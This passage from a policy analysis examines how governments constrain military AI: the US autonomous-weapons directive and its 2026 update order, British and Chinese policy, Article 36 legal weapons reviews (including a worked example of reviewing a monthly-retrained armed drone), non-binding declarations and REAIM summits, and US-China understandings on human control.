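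Software updates are harder to handle. A weapon that has already passed review needs a new one if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ "substantially" from what the officials approved. A programme that retrains its model every week has an incentive to judge each change too small to need review. An internal working group can advise on whether a weapon needs review, but only when a service or agency asks.

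The deputy secretary can waive the senior review for "urgent military need" if one of the reviewing officials requests it. The rule on human judgment and the separate duty to carry out a legal review still apply. But the directive sets no time limit on the waiver and does not explain what makes a need urgent.

### What changed in 2026

NSPM-11, President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to issue a new version of the directive and required a review of it every year. In July, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) still described the update as pending. As of early December, the 2023 text was still the latest public version. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have finished the update without announcing it.

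The White House text of NSPM-11 requires the update to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum does not repeat the phrase about human judgment. It requires AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when necessary. An officer can monitor and correct a system without deciding anything in advance, so a new directive could replace judgment with monitoring and still satisfy the president's order, though it could equally keep the old wording.

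NSPM-11 also cancelled National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden had signed in October 2024, along with its "associated guidance". A framework that accompanied the Biden memorandum had barred national-security agencies from some uses of AI. They could not take people out of actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. They could not rely on AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff. They also could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, or let it make the final decision on a person's asylum claim.

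The new memorandum, NSPM-11, prohibits using AI to conduct unlawful surveillance, censor free speech or embed ideological bias. Biden's framework required people to make particular decisions even where no statute did, whereas the surveillance rule in NSPM-11 adds little to existing law. One of the Biden framework's prohibitions has some support from Congress, which declared in the defence act for fiscal 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle of human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions.

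The White House defended the change by arguing that the Biden document had burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates". *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, dismisses the new memorandum's references to constitutional rights as "lip service". Horowitz, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, sees more continuity than change because both memorandums hold commanders responsible for how their forces use AI. He is right about responsibility, but a commander who is responsible for a decision may still have left it to software, and EPIC has the better case on the forbidden uses.

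Two further documents, both ordered by NSPM-11, could change this assessment. The first is a policy for AI in national-security systems that should match the rules for civilian agencies as far as appropriate. If officials take that seriously, exempt agencies would adopt some civilian limits by choice. The second is a classified annex, which could add restrictions or permissions that the public cannot read.

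### The targeting doctrine and the Pentagon's reply

The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 has a different function from the directive. Doctrine tells military staffs how to plan and fight, and does not authorise a weapon. According to Bloomberg, which reviewed the document, the doctrine calls current practice "human in the loop" because a person starts each action, and contrasts this with future actions that AI would initiate. The doctrine also says that future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

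Other passages are more cautious. An appendix on past attempts to automate targeting warns that automation does not replace human thinking, and commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing. The doctrine also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not provide any.

A Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. The official was describing the present and the doctrine concerns the future, so the two do not contradict each other. But the official promised more than the directive requires. The directive allows supervised weapons to shoot at incoming missiles without a person approving each shot, and the US Navy's Phalanx gun has been able to do that for decades using conventional software. "Critical" is also open to interpretation, and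 a statement to a reporter does not bind a commander.

Whether an action started by AI needs senior review depends on the action. If the AI picks a target and launches a weapon, the directive treats the AI and the weapon together as an autonomous weapon. If the AI sends out an unarmed reconnaissance drone, or adds a building to a list of targets that an officer later approves, no senior review is needed.

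### British and Chinese policy

Britain's rules cover more kinds of system but set fewer firm limits. In June 2022 the Ministry of Defence adopted five ethical principles for AI: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. In November 2024 it published Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which turns them into instructions for military and civilian staff. The main branches of the ministry must appoint senior officers responsible for AI. Project teams must assess ethical risks throughout a system's life, and the riskiest projects need approval from the top of the ministry.

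JSP 936 applies to AI across defence, so it covers software that recommends targets as well as weapons that attack them. That could matter soon, because Britain promised in its 2025 defence review to build a "digital targeting web" by 2027 that would connect sensors, commanders and weapons. The parts of such a network that are not weapons would fall outside Directive 3000.09 in the United States, but in Britain the teams that build them have to assess the risks.

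Britain requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons, a phrase as flexible as the American one. Under the 2022 policy, this may mean supervising a weapon in real time or setting its limits beforehand. In December 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, but the government declined. Britain therefore has no definition like the American one to force a review by the most senior officials when a project team thinks its weapon poses little ethical risk.

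China has published its views on what states, including itself, should do, but no comparable order to its own forces is public. In a December 2021 paper for a UN weapons conference, it urged states to keep weapon systems under human control. A 2022 working paper described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons as lethal, free of human control throughout their task, impossible to stop once activated, indiscriminate in their effects, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must meet all five conditions to be "unacceptable", the description would not cover a drone with an off switch.

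Chinese civilian law also leaves the armed forces to regulate themselves. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, makes the rules on military data. The commission may also have strict rules on AI, but foreign governments cannot rely on them without having seen them.

### Judging such limits by four tests

A drafter deciding whether internal rules can make up for an exemption can ask who may change them, whether they cover decision-support systems, whether outsiders can see whether the military follows them, and whether they stay in force after a change of government.

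| Rule | Who can change it | Decision-support systems | What outsiders can see | Change of government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon | Not covered, unless part of a weapon | The 2023 text, but not individual reviews | In force through three changes of president |
| Forbidden uses in Biden's 2024 framework | The president | Some, such as casualty estimates | The text | Trump rescinded it after 19 months |
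| British JSP 936 | The Ministry of Defence | Covered | The text, but not most project assessments | A Labour government built on Conservative principles |
| China's UN papers | The Chinese government | Unclear | The papers only | No change of ruling party |

A ministry that can change its own rules can keep up with fast-moving technology better than a treaty, which can take years to amend, but it can also easily weaken those rules without much notice. In 2026 the Department of Homeland Security, a civilian department with intelligence units, changed its AI directive so that its chief AI officer can waive any requirement, including bans on particular uses. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the officer must document the reasons and cannot override the law. The department kept its ban on arrests based solely on AI output, but the officer can now waive it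 as far as other law and government-wide policy allow.

The Pentagon's reviewers are under pressure because they work for a defence secretary who wants autonomous weapons sooner. Hegseth's memo of 30 September set up Project Agincourt, the effort to create the Autonomous Warfare Command. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the office in charge will develop a new way of buying weapons that emphasises rapid testing and fielding, and that the Army wants faster delivery of autonomous fires by fiscal 2028. More weapons will then need senior review, which the secretary's deputy can waive. Since the fiscal 2024 defence act, Congress has required the Pentagon to report changes to the directive within 30 days, but notification alone does not block a change.

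CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat decision-support software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system itself. This would close a gap in the rules. An officer who accepts a software recommendation within seconds has formally selected the target, so the weapon that strikes it counts as semi-autonomous and skips review by three senior officials. But a broad definition could also cover mapping and intelligence tools, and those officials could not review every update to all of them. The British approach of matching the level of approval to the risk is easier to run. A version for targeting software could cover only tools that nominate people or places for attack.

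Outsiders rarely learn whether militaries follow their own rules, but on 14 October 2026 the GAO reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets. It measured them against six principles for responsible AI from a 2021 department memo. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials from four projects told the auditors that their requirements did not align with the principles. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems after deployment. The office that teaches staff about the principles had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February.

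Ten survey answers cannot represent 300 projects, some of those ten projects were at an early stage, and the 2021 memo was guidance without the force of a directive, so the findings do not show that anyone broke Directive 3000.09. They are still evidence that an auditor with access can check a military's AI rules and publish useful results without revealing how a weapon works. The Pentagon could publish the number of senior reviews, refusals and waivers each year, also without revealing how weapons work.

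Directive 3000.09 has stayed in force through changes of president, including the one that ended Biden's list of forbidden uses. One likely reason is that the directive forbids no weapon, so a new administration gains little by scrapping it. The list banned particular uses and was associated with Biden, whose successor had campaigned against his AI policies. If this explanation is right, a military's internal limits are most likely to survive when they constrain it least, although two American cases are not enough to establish a pattern.

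A statute would be harder to remove. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations article that Congress should write the revised weapons rules into law once the Pentagon issues them. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports an early step towards legislation, but a committee's approval does not make law. Democrats will take control of the defence committees on 3 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). They could press for the updated directive and its approval records, though President Trump could veto any statute they passed.

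## Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires each member state to conduct a weapons review, which determines whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. A defence minister who can rewrite a directive cannot cancel this duty alone, because it comes from a treaty. Exemptions in civilian AI laws do not affect it either, so an army that is exempt from the EU's AI Act still has to review its weapons.

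### What states must review, and when

The duty covers any new "weapon, means or method of warfare", but the protocol does not define these terms. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, explains how states and scholars usually read them. A weapon is an instrument for carrying out attacks, including parts essential to an attack, such as a missile's targeting sensor. A means of warfare is equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects an army's ability to attack. A method is a general way of using either, such as sending drones in swarms.

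A state must carry out the review when it studies, develops, acquires or adopts the weapon. A light check is enough at the research stage. A state that buys a weapon must do its own review rather than rely on the seller's assurances or another state's conclusions. If a state decides that surveillance software made for its police would also be useful in war, the duty to review it begins then.

Reviewers check the weapon against all the international law that binds their state, including human rights and environmental law as well as the law of armed conflict. They consider its normal or expected use, not every possible misuse. They can approve it, reject it, or approve it with conditions. The protocol does not say who must conduct the review. Some states have standing committees, but a single official with the right legal expertise is enough. Most reviews are secret.

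### Which states carry out reviews

The protocol had 174 member states in 2021, according to Jevglevskaja's *International Law and Weapons Review*. China and Russia are members. The 22 states outside it included the United States, India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran, Turkey and Indonesia.

The United States reviews weapons and weapon systems under Pentagon policy, but not other means and methods of warfare. It denies that Article 36 has become customary law, which would make it binding even on states that never joined the protocol. Israel also reviews new weapons and calls this the best way for a state to ensure that it fights only by lawful means, but does not accept that it has to conduct reviews. According to Buchan, no other state outside the protocol is known to carry out reviews, and India has expressed scepticism about them.

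The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, argues that a duty to review also follows from the Geneva Conventions, which every state has joined and which require states to "respect and ensure respect" for that law. Buchan agrees but describes this duty as narrower. States would have to check a weapon before fielding it but not during research, and only for compliance with the law of armed conflict.

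Jevglevskaja's count of at least twenty reviewing states is the most detailed available, though its evidence varies in strength.

| Evidence of a review process | States |
|---|---|
| Confirmed to the ICRC by 2006 | Australia, Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, the United Kingdom, the United States |
| Jevglevskaja interviewed the officials responsible | Austria, Canada, New Zealand, Switzerland |
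| The government described its practice or affirmed that it complies | Argentina, Denmark, Finland, Israel, Italy, Mexico, Russia |

Eighteen of the twenty states are members of the protocol, about a tenth of its membership. Buchan still cites a 2019 estimate of fewer than twenty. The true number could be higher, since a state can review weapons without announcing it, or lower if some governments that claim to comply do little. The best evidence comes from states that have explained their procedures. *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) includes explanations from nine governments that answered a questionnaire.

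### Reviewing a drone that changes every month

Suppose an army wants to buy a small armed drone. A commander gives it an area to search and a time limit, and its software looks for truck-mounted missile launchers and attacks them without further approval. The supplier retrains the recognition model every month on new footage. The figures below are illustrative.

Reviewers begin by defining the weapon and its normal use. They should treat the drone, its warhead and its recognition model as one system, because the drone cannot choose a target without the model. They also need to know where the army expects to fly it, since approval for open desert would be little evidence that the drone is lawful in a town. They then look for specific bans. No treaty bans an ordinary explosive warhead. If the drone carried an incendiary warhead, Buchan would expect them to rule out its use against people.

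Reviewers next gather test evidence, with help from engineers. Suppose testers show the model 300 civilian trucks and it mistakes none for a launcher. A model that gets one truck in a hundred wrong would still pass this test about one time in twenty. The result also applies only to conditions like those in the test, so reviewers need separate trials for forest, snow and darkness. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* warns that a system validated only in temperate Europe may perform badly in the tropics, even if its training data included tropical terrain.

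Reviewers can then judge whether the drone can distinguish military targets from civilian ones. If it mistakes 1 percent of civilian trucks for launchers and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one misidentification is about 2 percent in a search area with two civilian trucks and about 40 percent in an area with fifty. The same drone could therefore be acceptable in an empty desert but not near a busy road.

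The reviewers must also check whether the army can limit the drone's effects. A small warhead, a fixed search area and a device that disarms the drone when its time runs out would all help. Under the law, commanders decide whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, because that usually depends on the particular attack. With this drone, the commander has to decide before launch, for every target it might find.

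Reviewers would probably approve the drone with conditions, such as flying only over open terrain with little civilian traffic and for no more than two hours. Buchan recommends writing such conditions into the rules that govern the weapon's use. Reviewers less satisfied with the evidence could allow only defensive use or require a person to control the drone throughout.

Buchan would require a new review only when a change to a weapon is material. A lighter airframe that saves fuel is not a material change, but one that lets defensive cyber software attack an enemy's networks is. Australia's 2024 guide goes further and extends reviews over an autonomous weapon's whole service life. Buchan rejects continuous review, but the two positions are closer when a weapon is retrained monthly, because someone has to test each version to find out whether the change is material.

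Retraining can make a model worse without triggering a new review, because small changes add up. If a review is required only when the error rate rises by more than half a percentage point over the previous month, a rate that rises by 0.3 points a month can go from 1 to 4.6 percent in a year without one. Comparing each version with the last reviewed version would trigger a review in the second month. Averages can also hide a problem, because a model may improve overall while it gets worse at recognising tractors.

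Reusing the same test every month makes it less reliable, because engineers will gradually tune the model to pass it. Testers therefore need new images that the supplier has not seen. Mistakes may also enter the training data. If a drone destroys a milk tanker it mistook for a launcher and nobody checks the wreck, the next version may be trained on the footage to identify tankers as launchers.

Time is the hardest constraint. If a full review takes six weeks, the supplier will release another version before the reviewers approve the last one. The army then has to fly either an unreviewed model or an old one, and the old one may also be dangerous if the enemy has changed its camouflage or started using decoys.

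A workable compromise would be for reviewers to approve a range of changes in advance. They would set the maximum error rate for each type of civilian vehicle and terrain, and an independent team would test every version before release. Versions within the limits could go to units immediately. A new type of target, a new environment or a failed test would require a full review.

### What reviews leave out

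Reviewers decide whether the armed forces can use a weapon lawfully, not how many decisions people should keep. They may require human control if the weapon would break the law without it, but that reason disappears once a model is accurate enough to comply on its own. The same law may therefore allow more delegation as AI improves.

Another legal argument, based on the Martens Clause, could lead to firmer limits. The clause appears in treaties on the law of armed conflict. In situations the treaties do not cover, it protects people through "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Some lawyers treat these as separate standards that a weapon must meet, which could rule out many systems that choose human targets. Buchan thinks state practice does not support this view and regards the clause as a guide to interpreting other rules. The United States told a UN meeting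 in 2015 that the clause does not prohibit any particular weapon.

States differ on whether decision-support software needs a review. Buchan counts three Israeli systems as means of warfare because they inform targeting, even though officers make the final decisions. Lavender marks people as suspected members of armed groups, Gospel identifies buildings and other structures as possible targets, and Where's Daddy? tracks targets to their homes. Buchan does not count software that maps terrain or helps ships navigate as a means of warfare. Under the American policy, reviewers would examine decision-support software only if it were part of a weapon system.

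A review of targeting software may still miss how people use it. For the targeting software Where's Daddy?, Buchan recommends that reviewers warn commanders about the risk to civilians and require a careful estimate of the harm before each strike. These measures address the effects of an attack, but they do not ensure that the officer who approves a name as a target has time to question it.

Most administrative tasks that armies delegate to AI do not get a weapons review. An army can let software rank soldiers for promotion or draft its budgets without one, because these tasks do not directly affect its ability to attack. Article 36 also does not require a review when an army gives its surveillance software to the police for ordinary police work.

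The review also does not cover a weapon's effects on society. Buchan notes that Article 36 requires a legal assessment, not an ethical or policy one. Kulveit and colleagues worry about losing soldiers who can refuse orders, but no rule of international law requires an army to keep such soldiers, so reviewers have no legal standard to apply. Privacy is a partial exception, because human rights law protects it. If an army's system is meant for mass surveillance, reviewers can have commanders consider limits on its scope and duration.

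### Ten days for a legal review

Hegseth signed a memorandum on 28 September 2026 to speed up the approval of systems that detect or stop drones. According to ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, lawyers should complete reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the required information. Equipment that is not a weapon, such as a passive sensor, will not need an extensive review. Officials can give interim approval when tests indicate low or manageable risk, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation.

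The Pentagon later circulated a corrected copy, dated 5 November. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that the new copy removed references to a deputy general counsel who was to provide legal help and a line about coordinating a "fielding review" with that lawyer. Completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the legal adviser of the task force that leads counter-drone work. Vincent reports no change to the 10-day target, so it probably still applies.

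The ten-day deadline for legal review is defensible for many of these weapons. It starts only when the lawyers have the information, so it does not include testing. A jammer that resembles one they have already reviewed may raise few new questions, and drones can attack a base before a slow review is finished. The deadline is harder to defend for a system with a new recognition model, because lawyers have to understand what the test results leave out. Some counter-drone weapons also do not go through the senior policy review under Directive 3000.09, which makes the legal review more important.

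The memorandum also creates uneven incentives. Officials must record a delay or refusal as a "risk of inaction", but neither Vincent nor ExecutiveGov mentions a similar record of approvals that later prove mistaken. Hegseth wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against drones. The American government considers its weapons reviews self-imposed, although they apply law that is not self-imposed.

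Other governments are also changing their procurement to adopt military AI faster. A 2026 report from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, argues that states should use these reforms to meet their legal duties, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. A contract for the retrained drone, for example, could require the supplier to deliver test results and a list of changes with every version. Adding this requirement would cost less before the purchase than after it, when the army already depends on the supplier.

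### Proposals since 2025

Several proposals deal with software that changes after approval. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) recommends a register that records the exact state of each system's model, with further checks during use. Permission to use a system could be withdrawn after an unauthorised learning update. The register and checks would show if a unit had loaded the wrong version of a drone's model, but reviewers would still have to decide whether an authorised version was lawful. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy in December 2025, suggests learning from reviews of cyber weapons, including when a learning system should trigger a new review.

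Other proposals would bring more systems under review. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that the law judges weapons by their effects and use, so computer code or a commercial AI system can become a weapon. This reading would close a gap in review by covering general-purpose models that armies buy. But a model that drafts letters and also suggests targets has no single normal use, so reviewers would have to examine each military use separately. In 2025, SIPRI recommended that states explore separate international talks on targeting software, because most existing discussions concern autonomous weapons.

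The ICRC wants new binding rules in addition to reviews. It observes that states have generally used autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians and often under human supervision. ICRC (2026) warns that states are loosening these limits. A national review can preserve the limits only if the reviewers decide that the law requires them, and reviewers in different countries may disagree.

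States object to these ideas on several grounds. The United States does not accept Article 36 as customary law, so it is unlikely to support an international text that treats reviews as a duty for all states. Stop Killer Robots (2026) sought a change in that direction at a UN meeting on autonomous weapons in March 2026, asking delegates to delete wording that presented weapons reviews and other measures as additions to states' legal obligations.

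Jevglevskaja reports that China and Brazil have doubted whether national reviews are useful for autonomous weapons, and that some delegations said in 2016 that reviews had limited value without common standards. The objection about standards is fair, since two states could test the same drone and reach opposite conclusions, but it is a better argument for agreeing on standards than for doing without reviews. Governments have begun to compare their methods. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) describes a March 2025 meeting in Geneva, the third in a series, where government experts voluntarily presented their national practice.

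Governments can also publish their review procedures while keeping individual reviews secret. Denmark released its regulation on weapons reviews in 2018, and Australia's guide is public too. Others could start by publishing their test for a material change.

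## Non-binding agreements among militaries

In weapons reviews, each government judges its own weapons by its own methods. Governments that want shared standards for military AI without negotiating a treaty have signed political declarations, which are joint statements with no legal force. A government may exempt its military from a civilian AI law while promising in a declaration that its military will use AI responsibly.

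### The American declaration of 2023

The United States presented its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at a summit in The Hague on 16 February 2023, and revised it later that year. Steene and Jenks (2023) reprint the revised text with a commentary in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons, helped to develop the declaration, so the commentary is a good guide to what the drafters meant but not an independent assessment.

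Endorsers agree to ten measures. Senior officials should oversee high-consequence uses of AI. Each system should have an explicit, well-defined use, and the armed forces should test it for that use throughout its life. People who operate a system or approve its use need enough training to resist automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's recommendation without thinking. The armed forces should also be able to respond when a system behaves unexpectedly, for example by switching it off. The remaining measures are to put the principles into practice, comply with international law, reduce unintended bias, take appropriate care, and keep documentation that defence staff can audit.

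The declaration covers more than weapons. Steene and Jenks explain that "military AI capabilities" include decision-support systems and software for payroll, recruitment and promotion. The declaration therefore applies to software that ranks soldiers for promotion, which Directive 3000.09 and legal weapons reviews do not cover.

However, none of the ten measures reserves a decision for a person. The introduction calls for "a responsible human chain of command and control", but an army could let tested software choose its targets, train the officers who supervise it and still claim to follow every measure. One safeguard that Steene and Jenks praise is itself automated. Some rockets carry software that destroys them if they go off course, because it reacts faster than a person could. The example shows that human control is not always safer, and it suggests that the drafters cared more about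 reliability than about who decides. The revised text also dropped the February version's measure on human control over nuclear weapons.

According to Steene and Jenks, the auditing measure concerns only a state's own defence staff, so outsiders get little from it. But endorsers also promise to release "appropriate information" about how they carry out the measures, and a member of parliament could reasonably ask for it.

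Thirty-two states had endorsed the declaration when Vice President Harris announced the total on 1 November 2023. The total rose to 47 later that month, according to *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023). China, Russia, Israel and Ukraine were missing from the early list. DailyAI's *31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI* suggests that China and Russia may have objected more to the declaration's American authorship than to its content. China's endorsement of a separate text at the Hague summit is consistent with this, but that text was also less demanding.

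The endorsers first met on 19 and 20 March 2024. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) reports 54 endorsers at the time and 161 participants from 60 countries, so some governments that had not endorsed the declaration also came. The endorsers planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States.

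It is unclear whether the Trump administration still supports the declaration. In February 2026 the United States declined to endorse a similar text, and its officials have rejected global governance of AI. But Directive 3000.09 remains in force, and Steene and Jenks cite it as an example of the senior oversight the declaration calls for. The update to the directive that Trump ordered in NSPM-11 will show the administration's position more clearly. If the Pentagon drops the senior reviews, it will abandon the best American example of a measure that the United States persuaded more than fifty states to accept.

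American practice also falls short of the declaration in places. The declaration calls for testing and assurance throughout a system's life, but GAO's 2026 audit found uncertainty about post-deployment monitoring in some Pentagon projects. GAO was applying the Pentagon's own principles, which are much the same as the declaration on this point.

### Three summits and three texts

The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which bring together governments, companies, academics and campaigners. The summits have produced three documents, none of them legally binding: the Call to Action (The Hague, February 2023), the Blueprint for Action (Seoul, September 2024) and Pathways to Action (A Coruña, Spain, February 2026).

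| | The Hague, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | A Coruña, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | People stay responsible for decisions made with AI | "Appropriate human involvement", including measures on judgement and control over the use of force | States and individuals stay accountable; no general clause on control over force |
| Decision-support systems | No specific rule | Listed among uses that deserve particular attention | Should support human judgement, not replace it |
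| Nuclear weapons | Nothing | Human control over actions critical to a decision on nuclear use | Nothing |
| Endorsements | More than 50 states | More than 60 states | 35 at the close, later 45 |
| Superpowers | United States and China | United States | Neither |

The Seoul Blueprint (REAIM, 2024) is the strongest text on the use of force. Under it, responsibility "can never be transferred to machines", and states should also take measures on human control over force. The later REAIM document (2026) keeps the principle on responsibility but drops the measures on human control. The omission matters because, as with NSPM-11, a commander can be responsible for a decision that software made.

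The A Coruña text is better on decision-support systems than Directive 3000.09, which contains nothing comparable for software outside a weapon. It states that such systems "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement", and that the right degree of human involvement depends partly on training and fatigue. An army could apply this by limiting how many recommendations one officer handles in a shift, or by requiring a second opinion above a certain number.

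The A Coruña summit also produced more instructions that can be checked. *Summit 2026*, from Spain's Foreign Ministry, describes the aim as turning agreed principles into "effective and tangible measures". Under these instructions, endorsers should write testing requirements into their procurement rules and doctrine, keep audit trails, report incidents, and appoint an official to coordinate responsible use. They are also encouraged to share their methods for legal reviews "where consistent with national security".

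The Seoul clause on nuclear weapons covers all actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use them. Because it includes "informing", it would apply to early-warning software used to alert a president to incoming missiles, as well as to the launch order. AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024) reports that China did not sign.

*The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), by two researchers at the Singapore institute RSIS, finds it unsurprising that the A Coruña text has no clause on human control over nuclear use, because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they use their arsenals. All of them voted against or abstained on a 2025 UN General Assembly resolution on AI and nuclear risk. An expert commission attached to the summits had recommended a binding agreement on human control over nuclear use, which the summit also did not take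 up. The paper's reasoning explains the lack of a binding agreement better than it explains the omission of Seoul's single non-binding sentence, which the United States had accepted. Leaving that sentence out did not lead the United States or China to endorse the text.

### Why fewer states signed in 2026

On the last day in A Coruña, 35 of the 85 states present, about 41 percent, endorsed the declaration (Waldersee, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, 2026). RSIS counted 40 three weeks later, and Spain's Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45. Even 45 is barely more than half of the states that attended. At Seoul, 96 states sent representatives (Lee, *South Korea summit announces 'blueprint' for using AI in the military*), and more than 60 percent endorsed the blueprint.

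Waldersee writes that China was not among the earlier endorsers. RSIS says that China endorsed the 2023 text from The Hague but not the 2024 one, and it is right about the 2023 text.

Several delegates told Waldersee that tension between the United States and its European allies made some governments hesitant to sign. RSIS mentions the fear that the United States might annex Greenland, as well as disputes over Ukraine and technology companies. The Spanish list gives this some support, because Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which rely heavily on American help against Russia, are absent. But Japan, South Korea and Canada also depend on American protection, and all three signed.

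Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), who advised on the process, said that some states were uncomfortable with more concrete policies. That discomfort probably kept some from signing, since a ministry can endorse a principle without consulting its procurement office but has to think harder about a testing requirement. But it cannot be the whole reason, because the Seoul text gained endorsements even though Lee describes it as more practical than its predecessor.

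Delay may also have reduced support for the summit. Spain had planned it for the second half of 2025, and RSIS thinks governments lost momentum while they waited. RSIS rejects the idea that a competing UN forum drew support away, because the Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored the UN resolutions.

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" because they want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries do. This is the same game as in the worked example, with armies in place of civilian industry. There is no penalty for breaking a declaration, so signing one does not change the payoffs. A declaration can still help a government that would hold back if it believed its rival would too, but only if the rival signs. Neither China nor Russia signed.

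Ukraine endorsed the A Coruña text in 2026 while at war and using drones that steer themselves to a target, which is some evidence that states at war will not always refuse such agreements. It was not among the early endorsers of the American declaration, which DailyAI attributed to its use of AI in combat. Perhaps the A Coruña text contained no commitments that would interfere with Ukraine's war effort.

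### Understandings between Washington and Beijing

An agreement between the United States and China could matter more than one with many endorsers, because it would restrain the military that each country fears most. On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. Two months earlier, China had declined to sign the Seoul text, which contained a broader version of the same commitment.

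The Lima wording covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information behind it. A president who has ten minutes to respond to a warning generated by software still makes the decision, but may have little basis for doubting the warning. The statement also has no provision for inspection or reporting. Both governments may still keep to it, since neither has much reason to want a machine that can start a nuclear war by mistake. They have more reason to let drones choose targets, because doing so might win battles.

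When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the U.S. and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' descriptions. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese government called it the "AI Dialogue". Both described an exchange of views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by or in November. Neither quoted passage mentions armed forces.

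Whether the planned US-China AI incident channel covers military systems depends on what the two governments decide to report. Analysts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mostly expect civilian cases, such as an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country or an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution added that an incident affecting nuclear command and control should quickly reach both leaders. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, pointed out that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. A military would need a separate arrangement because it does not report to a civilian regulator and would have to admit that one of its systems had failed.

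Military use came up openly in November. On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads on relations with China, said he expected the US and China to exchange practices for testing advanced models and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

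The Chinese account is more general. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report in the state-run *Global Times*, says Xi called for the two countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control. It does not quote him on military decisions. His phrase could include them, but a rival cannot hold China to a commitment that only an American minister has described. In 2024 both governments had used nearly the same words.

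Bessent also gave two different standards for when a human should be "involved". One covers "any military decisions", which would include the choice of a single target. The other covers only the launch of a "major military operation". If a general orders an offensive and software then chooses four hundred targets during the first night, the second standard is met, because a person launched the operation. The first might not be, although "involved" is vague enough that the general's order could satisfy it too. Directive 3000.09 already requires more than the second standard, so the Pentagon could meet that standard without changing anything.

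According to Udinmwen (2026), *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government had explained by 28 November how the understanding would work or who would monitor it. It is also unclear whether officials held the separate session of the dialogue due that month. The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. A joint written text containing the word "military" would be a real advance on Bessent's interview.

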